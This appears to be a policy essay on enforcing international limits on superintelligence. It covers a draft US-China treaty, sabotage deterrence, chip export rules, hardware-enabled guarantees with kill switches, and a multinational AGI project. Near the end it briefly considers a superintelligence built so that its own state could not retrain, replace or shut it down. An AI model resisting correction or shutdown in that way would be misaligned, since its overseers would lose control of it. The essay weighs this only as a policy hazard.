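Routine monitoring would cover American and Chinese data centres as well as everyone else's. For secret sites, which are harder to monitor, the draft lets any member request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But approval requires consensus, and no rule makes an accused Council member abstain. China could therefore block a Canadian request to inspect a suspected hidden data centre in China, but Canada could not block a Chinese request that the United States supported.

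The researchers modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. An AI inspection, however, would go ahead only if both powers wanted it. The Council would presumably also need consensus to declare a treaty violation, so either power could block a finding against itself.

The two powers could also check on each other through their own intelligence gathering and through the technical staff, who would have to tell both governments everything they learned. Other members would have no right to the staff's findings, so they could seldom judge an accusation for themselves.

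Weaker members would get one useful tool, because every member would have to offer asylum to people who reveal violations and to their families. A small country could shelter an American or Chinese researcher with evidence of a secret project, but it would still have to persuade somebody stronger to act on the evidence.

### Attacks on violators and outsiders

The draft lets any member take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that a state or group is developing superintelligence or is about to start. These actions can include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first. A member needs no prior approval to attack, and the other members promise not to retaliate if the attack is proportionate.

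Formally, Kenya and the United States could bomb each other's data centres on the same terms, but in practice only the United States could do so.

The attacker would also have less to prove than the countries that bombed Iran, because unauthorised training above the limits automatically counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. This prevents a long argument about intentions, but a state that broke a limit through carelessness or for a harmless purpose loses its best defence.

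Some of the restrictions on attacks seem to respond to the interventions in Iraq and Libya. An attacker may not annex territory or overthrow a government, and must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping. These are good rules, but the Council would judge only afterwards whether an attack was justified, and the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

States that never joined the treaty would also be targets. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article is about armed attacks, and it would have to be read very broadly to justify a strike on a data centre that has harmed nobody. American officials object to the International Criminal Court partly because the United States never joined it. A country outside the AI treaty could make the same objection, and could add that it would face an air strike rather than a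 trial.

### Why the Council would start with two members

The researchers' main reason is that an agreement cannot work unless both powers take part. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but let other countries continue, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They also want a council small enough to change the rules quickly as the technology changes. They leave later membership open because they expect states to bargain for seats.

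These are good reasons to give both powers a veto, but not to deny other members a vote. A Security Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto. An AI council could likewise require amendments to have the consent of the United States, China and a majority of the other members, while leaving emergency decisions to the two powers.

A council of two could also exempt its own members. The draft allows training above the upper limit for activities that the head of the technical staff considers safe, and that official would depend on Washington and Beijing for the job. The two governments could approve each other's large projects and refuse everyone else's. If both feared superintelligence, they would have a strong reason not to do this for general-purpose systems, but they would be more tempted to do it for profitable medical or industrial systems.

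Deadlock is just as serious a problem. The head of the technical staff can tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both powers approve it. A quarrel over Taiwan could therefore leave the limits out of date. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, which gives it leverage over both powers that few other places have. Under the proposal, it would follow the treaty's rules without being a member, as it now does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and so would have no vote.

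The researchers concede that governments could misuse the monitoring for authoritarian ends, but reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison is persuasive only to someone who already expects superintelligence fairly soon. Other critics reject such treaties entirely. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which would also make a treaty hard to enforce.

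### Deterrence by sabotage

Two rivals might restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) predicted that great powers would not let a rival build superintelligence alone. They would first spy on the project, then sabotage it covertly, then launch cyberattacks on its data centres, and perhaps finally strike them with missiles. The expectation of such attacks would deter both sides from trying, a result they called "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

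In the compliance condition, most punishments raise L, the loss that follows a violation, while sabotage lowers g, the gain. If a project would give a state a gain of 10, but its rivals had a four in five chance of wrecking it first, the expected gain would be 2, which might not cover the cost of the project. Stopping the project early matters because a state that succeeded might become too strong to punish, as after Bostrom's "safe first strike".

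IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank essay, restates the argument with China as the power that feels threatened and reviews objections to it. For the threat to work, a rival has to notice the project in time, be able to do enough damage and be willing to risk retaliation. The first condition may be the hardest to meet. Everyone can recognise a missile launch, but, as *The Closing Window* points out, nobody can tell what a system will be capable of before its developers train it. A rival might therefore strike too early or too late.

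Carrying out the threat could also ruin any chance of an agreement. The attacks on Iran's nuclear plants ended most inspections there, and a government that lost a data centre to sabotage would have good reason to hide the next one. Punishment between strong players backfired in a similar way in the experiments by Bone and colleagues.

States that cannot carry out the threat still get some protection from it. If China prevents the United States from building a superintelligence, Brazil is also spared from living under an American one. But Brazil has no say in when China acts, what China accepts in return for holding back, or whether China and the United States build a superintelligence together. The strategy would also keep advanced chips and the most capable models away from hostile states and terrorists, and powerful states would decide who counted as hostile.

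Computer sabotage is cheaper than missiles, so some fairly weak states might be able to use it. North Korean hackers have stolen large sums from much richer countries. This would partly restore the equality Hobbes described, in which the weakest can harm the strongest. But a weak state that damaged an American data centre would still have to survive the response. A world in which twenty governments could each sabotage a project on suspicion would also not be very stable.

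### Whether restraint is rational for both powers

Great powers would need less coercion to limit advanced AI if doing so served their own interests. The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is much gloomier, describing a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. Only the winner would get the benefits of a technology that puts the whole world at risk of extinction.

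Both views can fit a simple example. Suppose a state values winning the race at 10, losing it at −8 and a catastrophe at −40. The chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent if one state races and 35 per cent if both do, and two racers are equally likely to win. One state's expected results are as follows:

| This state's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −17.6 |
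| Race | −5 | −13.4 |

It is rational for two states to both hold back, as Martin and Kelly argue, but it is also rational for either to race if the other is already racing. They mainly need to be able to check on each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise argues that restraint is rational only for a state confident that its rival is constrained too, and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. In a second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on AI developers.

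If the chances of catastrophe are instead only 10 and 15 per cent, racing alone is worth 5, which is better than holding back, and racing is also the better choice when the rival races. Checking is then no longer enough to secure restraint, which requires an expected punishment of more than 5. The case for restraint therefore depends on how dangerous each government thinks superintelligence is, and two governments with the same information may disagree.

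The treaty's drafters think a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to persuade anyone. In this example, it would persuade a government that considered a catastrophe more than nine times as bad as the prize is good, and human extinction seems to meet that condition easily. It is harder to convince a government that the chance is 10 per cent, especially when the people advising it expect to control what they build.

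The game also has only two players. Even if both powers held back willingly, they would still want to stop everyone else, so their bargain could involve a lot of coercion of third countries.

### Keeping chips concentrated

*The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper from the institute that produced the draft treaty, lists fifteen developments that could make restraint impossible even if governments wanted it, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. They could still change their minds about refusing inspections or about threatening force. But they could almost never undo the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, because training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips while running it takes only a few.

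Powerful states can coerce others most easily while few places can make or host advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of those chips. The paper recommends keeping the number of such places small. Governments would allow chip-making equipment only into places likely to accept inspection later, and small buyers would rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips.

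This would make a future treaty easier to enforce and would not require bombing, but it would deliberately keep countries dependent on their suppliers. A country that rents all its computing power can lose it overnight, as easily over a trade dispute as over a dangerous training run. The policy would be easier to defend if suppliers agreed in advance to cut customers off only for breaking the AI rules.

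According to the paper, pressure or the threat of force could deal with a few small states that refused inspection, but the paper offers no comparable answer for the United States or China. Its particular concern is military data centres, because even an honest government might refuse to open them to a rival. Its best precedent is the START agreements, under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

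### The American chip rule

The United States already restricts access to chips to constrain its main rival, China, without any treaty. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries because they could not import them.

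Losing that access would probably slow them down, since training a leading model takes thousands of chips. How much it would slow them depends on how many good chips China can make itself and how well the United States enforces the rule.

The rule meets neither half of Hardin's formula. China did not agree to it, and it puts no limit on what American companies build. It also controls what firms in third countries may do with chips they have bought, so much of the coercion falls on states that are not in the race. It may work well as a way to slow Chinese AI, but it does nothing about the risk that an American company builds the dangerous system first.

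Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to cut off trade in AI technology to obtain one that slows both countries. For this to work, China has to believe that the pressure will end once it agrees, and it has little reason to believe that if the rule looks designed to preserve an American lead.

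China has some leverage too. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. American officials were still trying to restore normal supplies in September 2026. Each power can therefore withhold something the other needs, but neither has done so to make the other follow an AI rule. Chip controls give China a strong reason to build its own chip supply chain. If it succeeds, the United States will have used up its leverage before there is a treaty to enforce.

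### American and Chinese talks since September

The United States and China have so far agreed to little beyond talks. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents and an AI dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), which reported no major breakthroughs. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

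At the same summit, both governments said that Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons, which they found easier to agree on than any limit to their own AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). They did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Xi asked for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

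Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip curbs to test the relationship, and the pressure may grow. In early December, Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

The proposal for a superintelligence treaty lays out six stages on the way to safe superintelligence. The first two consist of joint declarations, secure communication channels and exchanges of information, and the recent agreements resemble parts of both. Negotiations on limits to training come in the third stage, and the limits take effect only in the fourth. Nothing the two governments have announced lets either inspect a data centre or impose a penalty. An incident channel could still prevent a war over a misunderstanding, which would be particularly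 valuable if sabotage became common.

### Who could coerce whom

| Proposal or measure | Strong on weak | Strong on strong | Weak on strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Training permits, inspections, sanctions and force | Training permits, spying and the threat of force | Complaints and inspection requests that either power can block, and asylum for informants |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Denial of chips and models | Threat of sabotage | Sabotage, for the few that could survive the response |
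| *The Closing Window* | Control of chip supplies, pressure and force | Mutual inspection and deterrence | No specific means |
| Martin and Kelly's two-player argument | Outside the game | Self-interest, with audits | Outside the game |
| American chip rule | Licences for data centres in third countries | Denial of computing power to Chinese companies | None |

The last column is nearly empty, and its entries depend on a strong state's patience or cooperation. The middle column is better than the original objection suggests, because the United States and China can each hurt the other, and a treaty could use that. But all of this depends on the two countries staying rivals. If they broke the rules together, or if one pulled far ahead, no proposal in the table would give anyone else a way to stop them.

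### Where the nuclear analogy holds

Chips resemble enriched uranium in that few countries can make them and large facilities are hard to hide. This gives suppliers a way to enforce a ban without fighting. A ban would also favour whoever was ahead when it began. Under the draft, countries could keep using models they had already trained, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. That head start could become more valuable the longer negotiations take.

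Coe and Vaynman's account of the nuclear bargain probably also applies to AI. Two powers could manage to coerce a few determined states if most others held back willingly. But the superpowers worked together to restrain nuclear suppliers, whereas the United States is now withholding chips from China. If China had its own chip industry, it might sell chips to the countries that Washington refused.

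The analogy with nuclear weapons is weaker for the technology itself. A bomb needs roughly as much plutonium today as it did in 1945, but estimates in *The Closing Window* suggest that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train today, 16 chips could train it in the same time after about eight years at the slow rate, or a little over two at the fast one. The draft treaty would let anyone own 16 chips without monitoring. It therefore restricts research as well as chips, so enforcers would have to watch scientists in every country.

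Disarmament would also be harder to verify for AI than for nuclear weapons. When South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs, inspectors could account for the uranium. But a leading open model's files take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a government has deleted every copy.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty could also survive some failures, and it is still useful even though four more countries have nuclear weapons than it allows. The AI treaty is based on the view that a single superintelligence is as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so it cannot allow exceptions like India or Israel. This standard would require more coercion of small states than the nuclear treaty did, and the two enforcers would have to be equally strict with each other.

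## Proposals that would let weaker states hold AI powers to an agreement

An AI treaty enforced by the United States and China works only while each can hurt the other. AI could end that balance quickly, because a country with better AI can use it to develop even better AI, and a small lead may grow until nobody can close it. A state that far ahead could break its promises without fear of punishment.

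This lowers L in the compliance condition, so a state that used to obey a rule might start to break it. Its rivals can foresee this, so even a sincere promise may be worth little to them today. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that such commitment problems can lead rational states to fight. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that they create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before anyone builds superintelligence.

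Nobody knows whether so large a lead is possible. It would require protection against nuclear retaliation, which is extremely hard to achieve. But Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that rival governments may act merely because they fear such a lead. They add that the officials who make a promise may have left office by the time their country becomes dominant, and that power may change those who remain.

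### Rules built into the chips

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building part of the enforcement into AI chips. Each chip would share a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that checks what the chip is computing. In the milder version, this processor would only supply proof that the owner is following the rules, and other states would decide how to respond to a violation. In the stricter version, it would block forbidden computations, such as training a model above a size limit without safety checks. Changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from several states, so no state could change them alone.

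Few states would trust a lock that a rival had designed, so two hostile blocs could each supply a checking processor. The device would shut down if the processors gave different results. Other countries could rely on it as long as the blocs did not collude. Inspectors would also test about one in every thousand finished devices very thoroughly, which would give them a 63 per cent chance of detecting the tampering if 1,000 devices had been altered.

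The stricter version offers weak states much more, because a country that cannot punish a violation gains little from proof of it. Yet Aarne and Petrie think the milder version would probably be more stable, because a state whose rival cheated could immediately drop the rules and start racing too. A weak state such as Portugal could not make that threat, though China could.

Their model of stability has the same limitation. It gives keeping the agreement a value of 1, winning a race 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe 0. If a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, cheating is worthwhile only for a state with at least a 74 per cent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Two equal rivals that could detect cheating quickly would each have about a 50 per cent chance, so both would comply. But a dominant state might have a 90 per cent chance even if everyone noticed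 its cheating immediately. Cheating would then be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1.2, and the state would comply only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 26 per cent.

A strong state could also evade the locks. It could secretly manufacture ordinary chips, build a data centre from old stock or report some of its locked chips as lost. Worst of all, it could find a flaw that let it unlock its own devices, then refuse to sign the updates that other states' devices needed to keep running.

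### A mutual veto among three blocs

Aarne and Petrie's simplest veto is an operating licence. Each chip would need regular permission to keep working, and each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding its signature. They expect blocs to use this power rarely, mainly as leverage to make a leader in AI slow down or share its technology. The arrangement would resemble deterrence by sabotage but be milder.

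Suppose bloc A has 60 units of AI computing, B has 30 and C has 10, and each unit is worth 1 a month to its owner. Every bloc's chips need a new licence each month, signed by all three.

Suppose A begins a project that could make it strong enough to ignore the others. C refuses to sign A's next licence, and within a month all 60 of A's units stop. A can retaliate by shutting down C's chips, but C would lose only 10 a month while A loses 60. More importantly, A cannot finish the project. The veto protects C even if A and B have secretly agreed to exempt each other, which was the danger in the earlier model with two large states.

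C can also blackmail A by threatening to withhold its signature. It might demand money or territory worth 20 a month, and A would be 40 a month better off agreeing than losing its computing. A could resist by threatening something outside the scheme, such as a trade embargo that would cost C 70 a month. But A could make the same threat when C had a good reason to stop A, so any such protection against blackmail also weakens C's veto.

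Requiring fewer signatures changes who can do what.

| Signatures needed to keep a bloc's chips running | Who can stop A's project | Who can blackmail A |
|---|---|---|
| All three | B or C alone | B or C alone |
| Any two | B and C together | B and C together |
| Any one | Nobody, since A can sign for itself | Nobody |

If two signatures are required, A can escape by buying B's support, and A and B can together shut C down. In all three of these schemes, the blocs that can stop a project are also the ones that can extort.

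Narrowing the veto helps more. If only a sixth of A's chips do frontier research and the licence covers only those, C can still stop the project, but its refusal costs A 10 a month instead of 60. The most A would pay for a signature falls accordingly. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar veto over research chips, with permanent fallback rules that would keep everyday uses running. They concede that these rules would be very difficult to build into early versions.

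The blocs could also deadlock over updating the rules. Suppose better algorithms have made the old training limit too generous, and B and C want to lower it. If the old limit stays in force until all three agree on a new one, A can keep it by doing nothing. If the old rules expire instead, everyone's chips stop, and the bloc that can best survive without them has the advantage. Aarne and Petrie would let each set of rules expire after perhaps three months but allow a majority to extend it. Letting any single bloc extend the rules would be risky, because A could publicly accept a stricter limit and secretly extend the old one for some of its data centres.

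### When one economy outgrows the rest

Even a perfect veto over chips would not control the factories, robots and weapons that AI had already helped to build. Aarne and Petrie warn that a guarantee to keep military forces at their current size could no longer be enough if states' technology and economic strength diverged greatly. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 20 per cent a year while the other grows by 3 per cent, after ten years the first is more than four and a half times as large as the second, and it could get there without breaking any rule.

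They distinguish two kinds of promise. A balance-of-power guarantee prevents one state from getting too far ahead, for example by capping its computing power or sharing leading AI models. A sovereignty guarantee lets a state pull ahead but forbids it to threaten others, perhaps by ruling out technology that would defeat their nuclear weapons. Leading states would much prefer to offer a sovereignty guarantee, but weaker states have good reason to insist on a balance-of-power guarantee early, because they may have nothing left to bargain with by the time someone invents an unforeseen weapon.

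### How the United States might demonstrate restraint

Patell and Guest consider the harder case, in which the United States has already pulled ahead, and ask how it could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The aim is to protect the United States itself, because a frightened nuclear power might attack while it still could.

Most sacrifices a government could make to show good intentions would not reassure weaker states. An aggressive government would also gladly spend money now, or commit to spending it later whatever happens, in order to be left alone until it was dominant. A public promise is a little better, because breaking it damages a country's reputation. But American voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to an adversary and won, and a dominant country may not care what foreigners think.

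A deposit that the United States would lose by attacking is more promising. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This works only if the host notices the attack in time and dares to act, and if the chips are worth more to the United States than domination. An aggressive government that valued domination at 1,000 and the chips at 200 would sacrifice the chips. It might also recapture them.

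The punishment could instead be automatic, such as a switch that cuts power to military data centres when sensors detect an American first strike. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 over Russian and Chinese objections. However, it could only restore sanctions on Iran, so it did not penalise the United States for leaving the deal.

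Another idea is to build weapons that can fire only after sensors detect an enemy attack. The owner would have a motive to fool the sensors into reporting an attack, and its enemies would have a motive to hide a real one. Most of the American arsenal would also need such limits, and rivals would need proof that the United States had not secretly replaced the limited weapons with unrestricted ones.

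Some of the measures could start sooner. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their AI models should behave, although they cannot yet make models follow such documents reliably. Congress could demand more say over the use of force, but the law would need to cover short operations. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, and a fast attack with AI-designed weapons might be over by then.

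Patell and Guest accept that these measures would probably not reassure a rival that was certain the United States would become dominant and abuse its position, but real governments are less certain. If a rival would attack only when it saw at least a 15 per cent chance of being destroyed, lowering its estimate from 20 to 10 per cent would prevent the attack.

The weakest states benefit least from this reasoning. The United States has a strong motive to reassure China and Russia because they could start a nuclear war, but it has no comparable motive to reassure Bolivia. A promise to all states would cover Bolivia too, but Bolivia could do nothing if the United States broke it.

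### When members may leave

Most AI treaty proposals cover the limits in much more detail than how those limits should end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines China and the NATO countries signing an agreement to cap training computation, with American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Finke cautiously assumes that signatories cannot shut down one another's AI. The great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations, which matter most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it.

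Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering risks such as uncontrolled AI and catastrophic misuse. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

The expiry date favors whichever side would be better off without the agreement. It gives weaker members a regular occasion to bargain, which states without nuclear weapons gave up in 1995 when they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. But it also gives the leader an easy way out, since a government that wants to resume training can object to every proposed condition.

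Finke set the notice period at four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken roughly that long. The period is meant to give members time to respond if an outsider starts to catch up. It would help them less if the leader withdrew, because both the leader and the other members could use the four months to prepare, and the leader would start seven months ahead.

Earlier treaties suggest that exit clauses tend to favour strong states. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, when it wanted missile defences and Russia was too weak to make it stay. North Korea also used an exit clause, but it faced sanctions after testing a bomb. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. That would make the treaty harder to leave lawfully, but a member might cheat instead.

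### Countries that supply the chips

Countries that cannot build leading AI may still be able to withhold what others need to build it. Besides Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, the American AI industry depends on optics, wafers, production materials and high-bandwidth memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that fewer than 20 factories matter for making AI chips. *The Closing Window* notes that new chipmaking methods have taken decades to mature, so a customer could not replace these suppliers quickly.

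If the Netherlands alone stops selling its most advanced machines, nobody else can supply them, whereas in an ordinary trade boycott other sellers can fill the gap. Such suppliers therefore need allies mainly to share the burden of any retaliation.

But an embargo works slowly. A state that has 100 units of computing and planned to add 50 still has its 100 the day after the embargo begins. It may also learn to do the same work with less computing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap, competitive models to better memory management and artificial training data rather than to the most advanced chips. Suppliers' threats are therefore most useful well before a dangerous project has the chips it needs.

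The suppliers are also vulnerable. American export rules cover some foreign-made equipment that uses American technology, and Japan's largest new AI project is planned to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. In June 2026, an American directive barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. Brookings concludes that middle powers (rich but not dominant countries such as Japan and Germany) should not use their supplies as a weapon, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

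Under a bolder plan published by Forethought, a research organization, middle powers would keep supplying the United States in return for guaranteed access to its best AI, and would be willing to sell to China instead if the United States refused. The threat works only if China would offer better terms and keep to them. Otherwise, the middle powers would just be choosing a different state to depend on.

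The same supplies are easier to use against weak states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the countries controlling chip exports could deny advanced chips to "compute havens", places that attract AI developers with lax rules. A small haven could do little to retaliate.

### Holding a coalition together

A coalition could agree in advance which actions would trigger which penalties, so that no member had to decide alone to anger a superpower. Some opponents of superintelligence want middle powers to sign such a pact, with penalties rising from export controls to complete economic isolation. The pact would take effect only once its members had a fifth of the world's population and economic output, so early signatories would not face retaliation alone.

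Even so, a superpower can bargain with coalition members one at a time. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes how great powers could offer middle powers exclusive access to AI in return for resources or manufacturing capacity. If a country values that access more than its share of the coalition's benefits, it has reason to leave, especially if it expects the others to stay and keep the coalition going.

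The United States already leads a framework that could have this effect, the AI supply-chain initiative Pax Silica, which Japan, South Korea and the European Union have joined. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that says membership is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Nobody outside the department knows whether it will send the letter, but the wording could cover a coalition of American allies as easily as a Chinese organization.

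Brookings proposes that middle powers pool computing power, buy systems together and keep openly available models as a fallback. This would make it harder for a superpower to punish them for insisting on a treaty, though it would not force the superpower to obey one.

Forethought's plan also has a last resort for middle powers that fall hopelessly behind. They would use their remaining influence to demand that American superintelligence refuse to help anyone crush them. This would bind the United States only if Americans could not retrain the system, replace it or destroy its data centres. The United States would in effect be handing military power to an AI permanently, which would create a danger at least as serious as the one it removed. Forethought compares checking such an arrangement to predicting who would win a civil war.

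### A joint project with weighted votes

Weaker states might have more influence as part-owners of the leading AI project than as outsiders. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that democracies jointly develop AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work, and eventually superintelligence. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop frontier training outside the project.

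The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and votes, and the other founders would split 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that kept the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could block them.

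The other states' ability to block decisions is a real check on American power, but they could not make a major decision without the United States, because together they would have at most 48 per cent of the votes. The draft treaty counts enforcement as a major decision, so the United States could block any action against itself.

The plan's short treaty text also leaves out the requirement for the founders' agreement. Companies could buy shares but not vote them. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and only the remaining shares counted, the American share of votes would rise to about 68 per cent. The United States could then make even major decisions alone. The omission may be a drafting mistake, but it would remove the other founders' main legal protection.

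The plan adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the project. Half the data centres would be outside the country, somewhat like the plants that the consultants of 1946 wanted to spread around the world. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. Their leaders would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. If any leader could use a switch alone, each of the nine could blackmail the project, as C could in the three-bloc example. If several had to act together, the United States could try to win some of them over. It might also disable the switches or copy the model before anyone noticed.

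The plan's model is Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States had about 61 per cent of the votes under temporary agreements in 1964. The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped each member's share of the votes at 40 per cent. By then, other countries were using satellites more and could bargain for a larger say.

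Forethought's treaty would also begin with temporary terms. Members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of developing the AI they set out to build, or by 2045 if that came first. Delay helped the weaker members in the case of satellites, but the final negotiation over AI might not start until the United States no longer needed their chips, money or consent.
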